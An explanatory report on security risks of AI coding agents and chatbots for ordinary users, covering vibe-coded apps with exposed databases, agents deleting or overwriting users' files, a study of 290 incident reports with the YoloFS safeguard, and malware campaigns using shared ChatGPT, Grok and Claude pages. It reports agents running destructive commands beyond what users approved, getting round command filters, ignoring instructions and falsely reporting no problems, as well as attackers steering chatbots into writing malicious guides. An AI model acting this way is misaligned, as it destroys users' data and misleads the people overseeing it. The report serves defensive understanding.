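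Palmer and Low worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable, so they had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. The Palantir engineer's finding also supports their basic claim, but their criticism of Lovable's response is one side of the story. According to Palmer, Lovable acknowledged the warning but didn't reply further, and a month later added a security scan that checked only whether an app had any rules, not whether the rules worked. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, marks it as disputed because Lovable considers each customer responsible for protecting the data in their own app. That arrangement is normal between a supplier and a professional developer, but it makes much less sense for a customer who has never heard of row-level security, and Palmer suspects that many hadn't understood it.

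The same thing happened on a larger scale in early 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder had announced, "I didn't write a single line of code". *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, which investigated the site, describes another Supabase database without row-level security. It exposed 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and login keys that would have let anyone take over any agent's account. Some conversations contained keys to people's accounts with other companies, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. The site's team closed the gaps within about three hours of hearing from Wiz, after several attempts. Wiz researcher Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded apps.

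These cases are close to those of ordinary users, but not quite the same. Palmer doesn't report whether the builders of the 170 projects could program, and a Lovable employee maintained Linkable. Moltbook's founder wrote no code but claimed to have a vision for its technical architecture, which not every user would have.

### People who never read the code

Nobody appears to have measured how the security of AI-written code differs between experienced developers and users with little programming knowledge. Perry and colleagues turned away anyone who couldn't interpret a simple loop, and Mousavi and colleagues required at least a year of experience with Java. Kahn and Hastings studied only scripts, and Deng and colleagues knew how much of each app an AI had written but not what its owner understood. Jha et al. (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and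 the Road to Secure Autonomy*, that experienced developers may be able to inspect the code while people with little programming knowledge may struggle to see its weaknesses. This is very likely true, and it fits the poor comprehension of beginners who try to read AI code.

Two studies give reason to expect that people who cannot read code will do worse. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 86% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the AI had suggested, so participants produced secure code largely by changing the suggestions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, used an automatic scanner to count new security weaknesses. It found 0.47 per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, 0.15 in changes that people and AI wrote together, and 0.12 in changes that people wrote alone. Human involvement seems to help, though the difference may also arise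 because people choose vibe coding for different kinds of project.

Sandoval and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they had the AI write the whole shopping list program by itself, accepting whatever compiled, as a person who doesn't read the code might. In the five programs they checked by hand, the compiling functions averaged 2.02 severe weaknesses, about the same as the students' work. Five programs from a 2022 model are weak evidence, but they suggest that human editing helps only if the person knows what to change.

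Comparing people with and without AI also makes less sense for this group, because someone who can't program would not have written a safer booking site by hand. They would have paid a developer, used a commercial booking service or kept a paper diary. No experiment here compares AI-written software with any of these alternatives, of which the paper diary is probably the most secure.

None of these experiments tested commands that a user pastes into a terminal, either. They looked for security flaws that an outsider could exploit later, which is appropriate for a website or an office tool. A command that tidies one person's photo folder may never be exposed to an attacker, but it can still delete the wrong photos, and a security review could miss that.

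## Files deleted by AI-issued commands

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise the desktop of his wife's Mac. Cowork, which Anthropic had launched the month before, is an agent that works on a user's files in response to plain-language requests in a chat window. It asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were over 15,000 photos, including pictures of children and friends' weddings.

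Davidov invests in technology companies, so he may know more about computers than an ordinary user does. But anybody might make the same request, and Anthropic built Cowork for ordinary users. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes Cowork as Claude Code with a less intimidating interface.

### What Davidov approved and what ran

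Programs such as Word create small temporary files while a document is open and sometimes leave them behind. Letting an agent delete these files is reasonable, but the photos disappeared in a different step. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot of Claude's explanation. While reorganising the photos, Claude's script had run `rm -rf` on the existing photos folder, which Claude had mistaken for "a separate empty folder". In this delete command, the `r` removes a folder and everything inside it, and the `f` turns off requests for confirmation.

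Davidov believed the agent had been trying to rename the folder. Macs normally treat "Photos" and "photos" as the same name, so a script written to handle two folders may delete the only one there. That could explain the mistake, but nobody seems to have published the script.

It is also unclear whether Davidov's approval allowed the script to delete the folder, or whether the script ran without another permission prompt. Reading the request more carefully probably wouldn't have helped, because, by his account, it was about different files. All the published accounts are based on his posts, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as alleged.

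The script had bypassed the Trash, as shell commands do, so Davidov looked for the photos elsewhere. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* gives the fullest account of his search. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, had already synced the deletion, so the photos were missing there too. His wife had never set up Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program. Software for recovering deleted files found nothing on the disk. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* offers a likely reason: the solid-state drives in modern Macs clear the space that deleted files occupied.

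Davidov then called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that can restore files for up to 30 days after deletion. Tens of thousands of files soon began downloading. The recovery depended on iCloud having stored the photos and on somebody noticing the loss within a month. Davidov later advised keeping Cowork away from "anything that is hard to repair".

Anthropic had also warned users that Cowork could take "potentially destructive actions", and suggested limiting it to a single folder and keeping separate backups, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Anthropic Claude Cowork*. But Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, which promotes the same task that Davidov set, invites people to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away". Someone who has walked away can't stop a destructive action, and limiting Cowork to a single folder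 gives little protection if that folder is the desktop.

### A tilde at the end of a delete command

Two months earlier, a Reddit user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes the command that Claude later found in the log. It was another `rm -rf`, followed by the project's tests, patches and plan folders and then `~/`.

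The tilde is shorthand for the user's home folder. On a Mac, this contains the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and most of what the user's apps have stored. The shell replaces the tilde with the folder's full location before it starts the delete command, so `rm` received four valid locations and deleted what it found in each. The command contained no error that the computer could have detected, because people sometimes do want to delete a folder inside their home folder, and they usually use the tilde to refer to it.

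The user lost the desktop, the keychain, where a Mac stores saved passwords, and the credentials Claude Code used to log in. Willison (2025) republished Claude's diagnosis the next day. When the user posted about the loss, they were still trying to find out whether it was reversible. Docker states that nothing could be recovered, but the user didn't confirm this in the original post, and Docker sells a product meant to prevent such losses.

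Nobody knows why the model added the tilde. Docker suggests that it may have treated the home folder as part of the clean-up, or imitated commands in its training data that had a tilde in the same position. An experienced programmer who read the whole line would probably have stopped the command, but an ordinary user would have seen three plausible folder names and an unfamiliar symbol.

The same symbol caused a loss in a different way in November 2025. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder whose name was just a tilde, and later tried to remove it. Removing the folder was right, but the command didn't put the name in quotation marks, so the shell interpreted it as the home folder. A user who asked what the command was for and got a truthful answer might still have approved it.

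Docker also describes an October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak, in which Claude Code began deleting files, starting at the top level of the file system. Thousands of attempts to delete system files failed because Wolak's account was not allowed to delete them, but all the files he owned were deleted. Wolak had not switched off Claude Code's permission prompts.

On Windows, a backslash can cause the same problem as the tilde. *CRITICAL BUG*, a July 2026 post on Google's forum for AI developers, is about Antigravity, Google's coding agent. The user had told the agent to delete the working folders it had created in that session and start again. According to the agent's explanation, a stray backslash made the delete command refer to the top level of drive C, which holds Windows and the user's documents. The deleted files didn't go to the Recycle Bin.

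The user at first described decades of files as unrecoverable, then reported that most had survived in cloud storage, although Windows needed a complete reinstallation. The account is also inconsistent about consent. The user complained that the agent ran the command without confirmation, but later explained that after months without problems they had got into the habit of clicking "approve".

### A study of 290 public reports

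Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked for patterns in 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had misused their access to files, or could have. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's pages for reporting software problems, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 agents, including Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61) and the code editor Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

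The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm. Another 49 were exploits, in which somebody had demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 described weaknesses not shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

The table shows their results for the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

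| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Type of damage | Overwriting or other unwanted writing 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Reach beyond the project | 42% in total: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
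| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

As the last row shows, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable. Some of the easy recoveries relied on Git, which records successive versions of a project's files. Programmers use it routinely, but few people use it for personal files such as photos.

Overwriting was more common than deletion, and it may be harder for an ordinary user to notice because the file keeps its usual name after the agent has emptied it or replaced its contents with a placeholder. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that erased a file and then reported that no problems had occurred. Davidov was relatively fortunate, because Claude told him about the mistake while iCloud still had the photos.

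Most of the reports concern programming projects, but some describe the loss of other files. Claude Code deleted teaching materials that a user had collected over years, when it should have archived the ones it couldn't categorise. Codex deleted personal photos over two days, despite written instructions to delete files only inside the project folder. Another user reported that Codex's Windows app, running with full access, had deleted more than 370 gigabytes of files outside the project, and at least eight others described similar losses.

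In another case, Cowork destroyed 110 sensitive legal documents even though it made copies before deleting the originals. iCloud had left empty placeholders on the Mac for documents it was storing online, and Cowork copied those placeholders. The command worked as written, and a person who checked the new folder would have found all the expected file names.

Estimating how often agents destroy files would require knowing how many sessions people ran, including the uneventful ones that nobody writes about. Claude Code had 97 reports and Cursor had 37, but that doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since the difference could come from the number of users or from how each company collects complaints. The 40% figure may make the typical accident look worse than it is, because people who lose everything have more reason to post than people who restore a file in a minute. Other losses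 probably go unreported, because ordinary users are unlikely to file a report on GitHub and some people may not notice that a folder is missing.

### Causes in the model, the software and the user

A report could have several causes. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, the agent software in 218 and the user in 105. The agent software is the program that runs the model's commands and decides which ones need approval. These counts include the 83 weaknesses, and many entries in the list are complaints about faulty permission settings or sandboxes, so the software's share of actual losses may be smaller.

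The most common model failure, found in 130 reports, was an action that didn't match what the user wanted. Sometimes the model did the wrong task, such as deleting a folder that the user had asked it to rename. Sometimes it deleted more than the user asked, as when a user told GitHub Copilot to delete the files it had created and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 reports, the model attempted the right task but used a tool incorrectly, as with the folder named after a tilde.

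Telling the agent to be careful doesn't reliably prevent deletions. In 56 reports the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of these the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. This can happen because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. When a session gets long, the agent software summarizes the earlier part and may leave out a rule such as "never delete anything". Even a more capable model can't follow a rule it no longer receives. The user may still see the rule in the chat and assume that it applies.

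Another 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which text hidden in material that an AI reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker can use this method to exploit the agent's access to the user's files, but all the deletions described above happened without an attacker.

Protections in the agent software often failed because they covered only some of the ways to perform an action. Rules for an agent's built-in file tools, like those in Claude Code, don't apply to shell commands. In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to do what the software had forbidden or restricted elsewhere.

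In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user said they had twice lost a project and everything else in the folder containing it. A Cursor representative explained that the product's File-Deletion Protection covers the editor's own tools but not delete commands in the shell. A user who turns on a setting with that name could reasonably expect it to protect files from deletion. Nobody in the thread established what had deleted the files, or whether the user had been running Cursor's agent or Claude Code.

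Many agents therefore also filter shell commands by comparing them with lists of patterns. Such a filter checks the text of a command, not its effects, and this weakness appeared in 52 reports. Codex, for instance, blocked `rm` but could still delete files with a few lines of Python. A list long enough to match every method of deletion would also match many harmless commands.

Strict rules can also backfire when they lead users to turn protections off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In most of the 105 reports where the user played a part, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31 of the 105, the permission prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

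### Backups and folder limits

A backup is the simplest protection against these accidents because it works whatever the cause, even if the user doesn't understand the command and the agent doesn't recognise its mistake. The backup has to be a separate copy, which services such as iCloud Drive don't provide, though many people with cloud storage may think they have one. These services keep a folder the same on every device, so deleting a file on one device deletes it on the others. Davidov's recovery relied on the 30-day grace period, which would not have helped someone who noticed the deletion later.

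The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a developer who lost a website's database, which held two and a half years of records, along with the saved copies he had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, restored the data within about a day. Someone who copies a photo folder to an external drive could lose both copies in the same way if the drive stays plugged in and the agent has access to it. Unplugging the drive before starting the task avoids this.

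Limiting the agent to one folder reduces how much it can damage. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends creating a folder for Claude to work in instead of giving it broad access, and keeping backups of important files. A separate folder works well for turning receipts into a spreadsheet, but much less well for tidying the desktop, because the agent then needs access to the files the user would least like to lose. A cautious user could copy the desktop to a new folder, have the agent organise the copy, and keep the original until they have checked that no files are missing from the copy.

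The software has to enforce limits on which files an agent can delete, because the agent may not follow a written instruction. The Codex user who lost personal photos had written that the agent should delete files only in the project folder. In Cowork, the user chooses which folders to connect, and the software keeps the agent out of the rest.

Anthropic says Cowork now always asks before permanently deleting files, even in the mode that skips all other approvals. The rule is sensible, but Davidov was also asked about deletion, and the photos were deleted anyway. The rule also doesn't cover overwriting, the most common type of damage in the study. On the same help page, Anthropic tells users that they shouldn't expect to check every command and should instead watch for surprises, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned. This is easier for an ordinary user than reading code, but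 a delete command may finish before anyone reacts.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and connections a command can reach. Docker says its sandbox would have contained the home-folder deletion because the agent runs inside a small virtual computer with its own file system, where the user's project folder is the only part of the real disk that appears. The shell would have expanded the tilde to the virtual computer's home folder, and `rm` would have emptied that folder instead of the user's. The user could still have lost the project, but not the other files on the Mac.

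A sandbox would not have protected the Davidovs' photos, because Cowork already ran in one. When Cowork came out in January, Willison found that it started a virtual machine on the Mac and gave that machine access only to the folders the user had selected. But users had to share the files they wanted Cowork to organise, and it could then delete them. Since October, new Cowork tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers, with access to connected folders through an app on the user's computer. Anthropic says this isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" with the access it has.

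Some sandboxes can make a shared folder read-only, so commands can read the files but not change them. An agent could then search a photo collection or list the duplicates without any risk of deleting photos, but it couldn't move photos into an album folder.

Sandboxes also obstruct legitimate work, because programs often need files from elsewhere on the computer. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which a sandbox was poorly suited to the task, including some where it blocked tests or prevented the agent from using the graphics processor. When a sandbox blocks a command, the agent software typically offers to run it again outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, some people switch the sandbox off.

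The researchers compared six coding agents in early 2026, and none of them enforced a sandbox that users couldn't leave. Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot had a sandbox that users needed to switch on. Codex and Cursor used one by default but could fall back to running without it, and OpenCode had none. Cowork is better for ordinary users because it sets up its sandbox without requiring them to know what one is. Docker's version is harder for people who can't read commands, because it requires them to type several.

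### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between an AI agent's commands and the disk. The agent can keep working, but YoloFS holds every change until the user accepts or rejects it. The name comes from "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.

When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent in an index and leaves the real file where it was. When a command edits a file, YoloFS applies the edit to a copy. Renaming a file changes only its entry in the index. The agent sees the folders as though all these changes had happened, so it can carry on with the next step. The agent can't accept its own changes. If the user rejects them, YoloFS discards the index and the copies, and the disk is as it was before.

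YoloFS also keeps a journal and, by default, marks a snapshot in it after every command. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. It can also reverse that decision, because returning to a snapshot doesn't erase the later history.

Git can also restore deleted files, but only those it tracks, and it keeps its history in a folder that an agent can delete. Ordinary disk snapshots cover more files, but restoring a whole disk could also discard an email or document that the user saved while the agent was working. YoloFS records the agent's changes separately.

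For an ordinary user, the most useful difference is probably that a permission prompt may show a line of code they can't read, while a list of changes shows that a folder called "photos" will disappear. Davidov could have rejected that deletion. But the list for a cluttered desktop might include thousands of moved files, and one deleted folder would be easy to miss. The researchers didn't test how well people review such lists.

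Researchers tested whether agents notice damage. They prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as an error checker that deleted some of the code it was checking. In three projects, the cause was in a readable script. In five, finding it required opening one or more further files, and in three it was inside a program whose source code wasn't available. They gave the tasks to Claude Code, with and without YoloFS, and to Codex, Copilot and Gemini without it.

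Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Copilot did the same, though it asked about a different task. Gemini failed nine and couldn't run the command in two. Codex asked every time to run the command outside its sandbox, but its request didn't mention the hidden effect, so the researchers didn't count this as a success.

With YoloFS, Claude Code recognised the damage and undid it in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the check for code errors, it saw that two files were missing, judged this unusual for such a tool and returned to the previous snapshot. In the other three tasks, it accepted changes that looked like part of the job. One script copied a project's source files to a new location and deleted the originals, which Claude took to be normal. YoloFS was still holding these changes, so the user could have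 rejected them, but only if they noticed what Claude had accepted.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only part of the problem. The researchers wrote the tasks, and all the damage came from programs the agent ran, not from mistakes in its own commands. An agent that wrongly treats a folder as empty might detect its mistake when given a list of deleted photos, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

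A second test used 112 routine operations, such as reading, copying or deleting one file, to check whether YoloFS hinders ordinary work. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 without it, because it could change project files freely and had to ask only about access to other places. Codex also averaged 0.4 requests, while Copilot averaged 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. A program automatically approved every request, so the test did not measure how well a person would answer them.

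YoloFS is free, but it currently works only on Linux and setting it up involves typing commands, so few ordinary users could adopt it. Apple, Microsoft or the makers of coding agents could build the same idea into their own products.

It also can't undo everything. Once the user accepts the changes, they apply to the real files, and fixing a mistake discovered the following week again requires a backup. It doesn't control what an agent does through an online service, so it wouldn't have protected the website database that Amazon restored. Restoring files also can't make a saved password secret again after a command has sent it to a stranger.

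For secrets, YoloFS therefore has to block access in advance. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user, naming the file and the program trying to open it. If the user doesn't answer in time, it denies access. A request to read a file of login keys is clearer than a line of code, but an ordinary user may not recognise the file's name or know whether the task needs it. A user who wrongly allows access would have to find out that someone had taken the keys or password, and then replace them.

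## Malware instructions placed on real chatbot pages

Since late 2025, criminals have been publishing harmful commands on the real websites of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude to profit from people who run them. Most of these commands install an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to an attacker.

The best-documented case is an infection that Huntress, a security company, investigated on December 5, 2025 and described in *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*. A Mac user searched Google for how to clear disk space. Near the top of the results were two shared conversations, one on ChatGPT's website and one on the website of Grok, a rival chatbot. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and infected the Mac by pasting a command from it into Terminal and typing a password when asked.

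### An attacker's conversation with ChatGPT

The victim found this answer through Google, in a conversation that attackers had held with ChatGPT earlier. According to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, an overview from August 2026, the attackers steered the chat towards a harmful "fix" and published it with ChatGPT's share feature, which puts a copy of a chat at a public address. They then manipulated Google's rankings so that the page came up for common troubleshooting questions.

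Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) explains how attackers prepared a similar page. They worded their requests to get ChatGPT to write the guide they wanted, then cleaned up the earlier part of the dialogue so that it wouldn't arouse suspicion.

Huntress's team repeated the Google search in several wordings and kept finding planted conversations, including Grok pages with the same instructions. It doesn't report asking either chatbot the question in a new conversation. Some news coverage blurs this difference. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reports that both chatbots "replicated the attack vector", which sounds as though anyone who asked the same question would have received the same command. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to clear disk space might have got poor advice, as Oakley did about malware, but they would not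 have been reading a page that an attacker had prepared.

### From one pasted line to stolen data

The command downloaded a script and ran it immediately, as Homebrew's installation command does. Unlike Homebrew's readable address, this script's address was encoded as random-looking characters that the Mac decoded only when the command ran, so even a user who knew to check the address could not have read it.

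The script first asked for the system password, in plain text inside the terminal window. It checked in the background that the password was correct, saved it unencrypted in a hidden file, and used it to run further commands as root, with more rights than the user had. The victim saw one password request during what looked like a maintenance job.

The script then downloaded the main program, a version of Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS). Before going further, it checked that it was running on a real Mac and not in a virtual machine, where researchers often study malware. It stored AMOS in the user's home folder under a name that starts with a dot, so the Finder doesn't normally show the file.

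AMOS looks for passwords saved in the major browsers, the contents of the Mac's keychain, and the files of popular cryptocurrency wallets. It also copies cookies, the small files websites use to recognise someone who has already logged in. A thief who has them can sometimes enter an account without the password. It packs everything into one archive and sends it to the attacker's server.

The script also looked for Ledger Wallet and Trezor Suite, two apps for managing cryptocurrency. If it found either, it replaced the app with a fake copy that prompted the owner to re-enter their seed phrase, the list of words that restores a wallet and gives anyone who has it control of the money.

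The malware kept running after the command finished, and closing Terminal would not have stopped it. Another hidden script checked every second whether AMOS was running and restarted it if not, and the whole setup started again after a reboot. Huntress's first alert recorded data leaving the Mac. Huntress lists the data AMOS looks for but does not say what this person lost.

### What the user could have checked

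This page ranked high in search results, had the right web address, looked professional and gave advice that made sense, which are all things a careful person can check.

Attackers had arranged for the ChatGPT link to appear high in Google's results, which made it look as if Google endorsed it. How they did so is slightly unclear. Huntress says they manipulated the rankings, while Engadget calls the link sponsored, which would mean that someone paid for it.

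The malware instructions were on pages at the chatbot's genuine address. Users have learned to watch for misspelled imitations of well-known sites, and that check works because the address identifies the company that runs the site, but it doesn't identify who wrote a page there. Kaspersky points out that criminals had already exploited the same gap at Dropbox, Google Docs and other services that let anyone share material under the company's own address.

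The page was also a real ChatGPT conversation, with numbered steps, neatly formatted code and assurances that the procedure was safe. The advice was plausible too, because people use Terminal for maintenance and chatbots suggest it so often that users might have expected it. Huntress adds that users routinely copy commands from Apple's support forums and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

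On the page that Kaspersky found, a line above the chat identified it as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous person, and the address contained the word "share". Kaspersky thinks a careful user would realise immediately what this meant. That seems optimistic, because the advice did in a sense come from ChatGPT, and a reader who has never shared a chat could easily take the line as confirmation of that.

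Huntress describes the attack as having "no red flags", which slightly overstates the case. An experienced user might have balked at the encoded string or at the password request, which didn't look like a normal macOS dialog. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, about a later series of attacks, advises particular suspicion of commands that contain unreadable strings, but this doesn't help ordinary users, who find every command unreadable. The password request doesn't help them either, since the legitimate `sudo` command also asks for a password with a plain text prompt in the same window.

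Kaspersky suggests pasting the command into a chatbot and asking what it does and whether it is dangerous, which requires no knowledge of code. Kaspersky says ChatGPT usually handles this check fairly well, but shows only one example, in which ChatGPT advised against following the instructions from the fake guide. A user who believes ChatGPT has just recommended a command also has little reason to ask ChatGPT whether it is safe.

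### Why macOS raised no warning

macOS has several defences against harmful downloads, but they mostly guard a different route. When someone downloads an app in a browser, the Mac marks the file as quarantined. Before the app first opens, a system called Gatekeeper checks whether a known developer has signed it and whether Apple has scanned it, a step called notarization. To infect a Mac this way, an attacker usually has to talk the user into overriding a warning.

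Microsoft explains that a command pasted into Terminal can avoid these checks because the user runs it directly instead of opening a downloaded app. Huntress found that Gatekeeper did not inspect shell scripts or one-line commands. `curl`, which fetched the malware, doesn't attach the quarantine mark either. The attacker's script included a step to remove the mark anyway, which puzzled Huntress because there was nothing to remove.

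The protections therefore worked as designed, on the assumption that anyone who ran a command in Terminal understood what it would do. Entering the password seemed to confirm this. Apple has since added a warning in macOS 26.4 that appears when someone pastes a suspicious command.

### ClickFix, and whether this was a case of it

ClickFix frauds get people to run a harmful command themselves. On Windows, they usually start with a web page that imitates a CAPTCHA, a test to check that a visitor is human. The page copies a command to the visitor's clipboard and tells them to open the Run box, a window that starts programs by name, then paste the command and press Enter. The visitor thinks this completes the test. The attacker needs no flaw in the browser or in Windows, and security software may allow the command because the user ran it. Microsoft (2026) describes a newer variant that sends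 people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell instead, where long scripts are more likely to run properly.

Microsoft (2025) reported in August that ClickFix had been growing for a year. By 2026, ClickFix accounted for more than half of the activity Huntress detected from loaders, which are malware that delivers other malware (*That “Friendly” Prompt is ClickFix*). The share may be different on home computers that no security company monitors.

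Attackers who run their own ClickFix sites have to work to keep them hidden. Microsoft tracked more than 250 web addresses that posed as Mac download sites. The sites checked each visitor's browser, screen and graphics hardware, and showed the harmful command only if the visitor seemed to have a real Mac. Others got a blank page or a decoy, such as an advertisement for a browser add-on, so a friend who checked the link on a Windows laptop might have said it was fine. A page on ChatGPT's site needs much less of this disguise, because users and security filters already trust the address.

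Huntress wrote of the December infection that "this incident is not ClickFix". It didn't define the term, but it associates it with fake human-verification tests, where victims don't realise what they are running. The person with the full disk, by contrast, had a real problem, looked for help and knew that they were running a command. Kaspersky classed its own, nearly identical case as a variation of ClickFix because, as in other ClickFix attacks, the user runs a command that downloads and executes an attacker's code. Sophos, another security company, also counts shared ChatGPT conversations among the ClickFix campaigns it has seen on Macs. Huntress has since moved closer to this view, and in its August 2026 overview it calls the December instructions "ClickFix-like".

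The broad definition describes the mechanism better, but the narrow one is useful for deciding what to tell people. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) gives the standard advice that no legitimate website will ever ask a visitor to paste something into Terminal. This rule is easy to remember and correct for CAPTCHAs, but it is false for websites in general, since Homebrew's home page has instructions to do exactly that. A user who learns the rule and then sees legitimate exceptions will probably conclude that it doesn't apply to installation guides or repair instructions, and the December page looked like one of those.

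### Fake guides to a browser and to Claude

In December 2025, Kaspersky found a guide for people who wanted to install ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's new browser for the Mac. A paid Google ad led to a shared conversation on ChatGPT's site with what looked like installation steps. Following them ran a script that asked for a password, as in the Huntress case, and kept asking until the user entered the right one.

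This version of AMOS also took text, PDF and Word files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, as well as files from the Notes app. Someone who owns no cryptocurrency could still lose passport scans kept on the desktop. The attackers also installed a backdoor, a program that let them control the Mac remotely and started again whenever the computer restarted.

In spring 2026, criminals did the same with Claude. Trend Micro followed one operation from April 8 to June 14. It began with Google ads for fake download pages on GitLab, a service where programmers store code and publish simple websites. On May 6 the ads began to point to shared chats on Claude's own site, and from May 21 Trend Micro saw the operation only there. Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) credits a security engineer, Berk Albayrak, with reporting such chats publicly on May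 10. These chats were written to look like Apple Support guides and told the reader to open Terminal and paste a command.

The command led to MacSync, another infostealer. The script first checked for a Russian keyboard setting and stopped if it found one, presumably because the criminals wanted to avoid victims in certain countries. Otherwise MacSync took browser passwords, cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, files that programmers use to log in to other computers. A thief with a programmer's SSH keys may also be able to get into an employer's servers.

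About 83% of the traffic came through lures about AI tools for developers. Trend Micro thinks the attackers chose developers because they are used to pasting commands without suspicion. The security company Push Security studied a similar campaign on ChatGPT's site. In Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware*, its researchers give nearly the opposite explanation, arguing that AI tools have made it normal to install software by running commands, including for people who can't tell a safe command from a harmful one.

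Both explanations could be true, since the same ads would have reached both groups. Trend Micro found that searches as simple as "claude" and "claude download" led to the malicious chats, and plenty of people who have never programmed would type those. The same operation ran pages about cleaning up a Mac's storage, so ordinary users were apparently among its targets from the start.

Trend Micro announced "over 2,000 victims", but its figures for the six waves of the operation count hits on the pages, and the company doesn't report how many visitors ran the command. The hits total 2,530, including 626 on the shared Claude chats. Huntress confirmed at least one infection of this kind. A person searching for Claude on a Mac clicked a sponsored result, followed a fake Apple Support guide and lost passwords, cookies and the keys to cloud services.

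### "Plus 5.6", a custom GPT

Shared pages can also link people to malware. In the campaign that Push Security discovered on May 29, 2026, Google ads led to a page on ChatGPT's site. Instead of a chat, the page showed a false announcement that the web version of ChatGPT was down, with a link to malware disguised as its desktop app. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, describes the same kind of page.

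In September, attackers made this trick interactive by using a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and can share on ChatGPT's website. They named it "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official OpenAI model, and bought Google ads so that people searching for "chatgpt" would find it. Keverenge (2026), in *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware*, reports that the GPT gave essentially the same reply whatever the user typed, claiming that ChatGPT was having availability problems and offering a link to a backup site.

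The person with the full disk had read someone else's finished conversation, but people who used Plus 5.6 typed their own messages to a live chatbot. It was following an attacker's instructions, and nothing in the web address revealed that. The harmful command was on a page the chatbot linked to, not in its reply. The page was built with Google Sites, a free tool for making websites, and imitated a security check by Cloudflare, a company whose human-verification tests appear on many real sites. As in ordinary ClickFix, the user was meant to paste the command into Windows.

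The command installed a remote access trojan, or RAT, which gives an attacker extensive control of the computer. According to Keverenge, the attacker can view the screen, search files, switch on the webcam and microphone, and install more malware. The attackers got the RAT running by making genuine programs signed by Canon load the malicious code. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026), a news report, links at least 40 infections to the campaign, but Zorz quotes Huntress as saying that it responded to at least 40 incidents stemming from the Google Sites address and confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. It is not clear how the other victims reached the fake security check, so the campaign as a whole is much better evidence about ClickFix than about chatbots.

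In July 2026, Huntress found a fake download page for Claude's desktop app on Claude's real website. The attackers had made it as an Artifact, a small page or program that Claude creates and users can publish. People who found the page through Bing clicked its download button, which took them to another site that delivered a remote access trojan (RAT). The campaign hit more than 29 organisations and did not require victims to paste a command.

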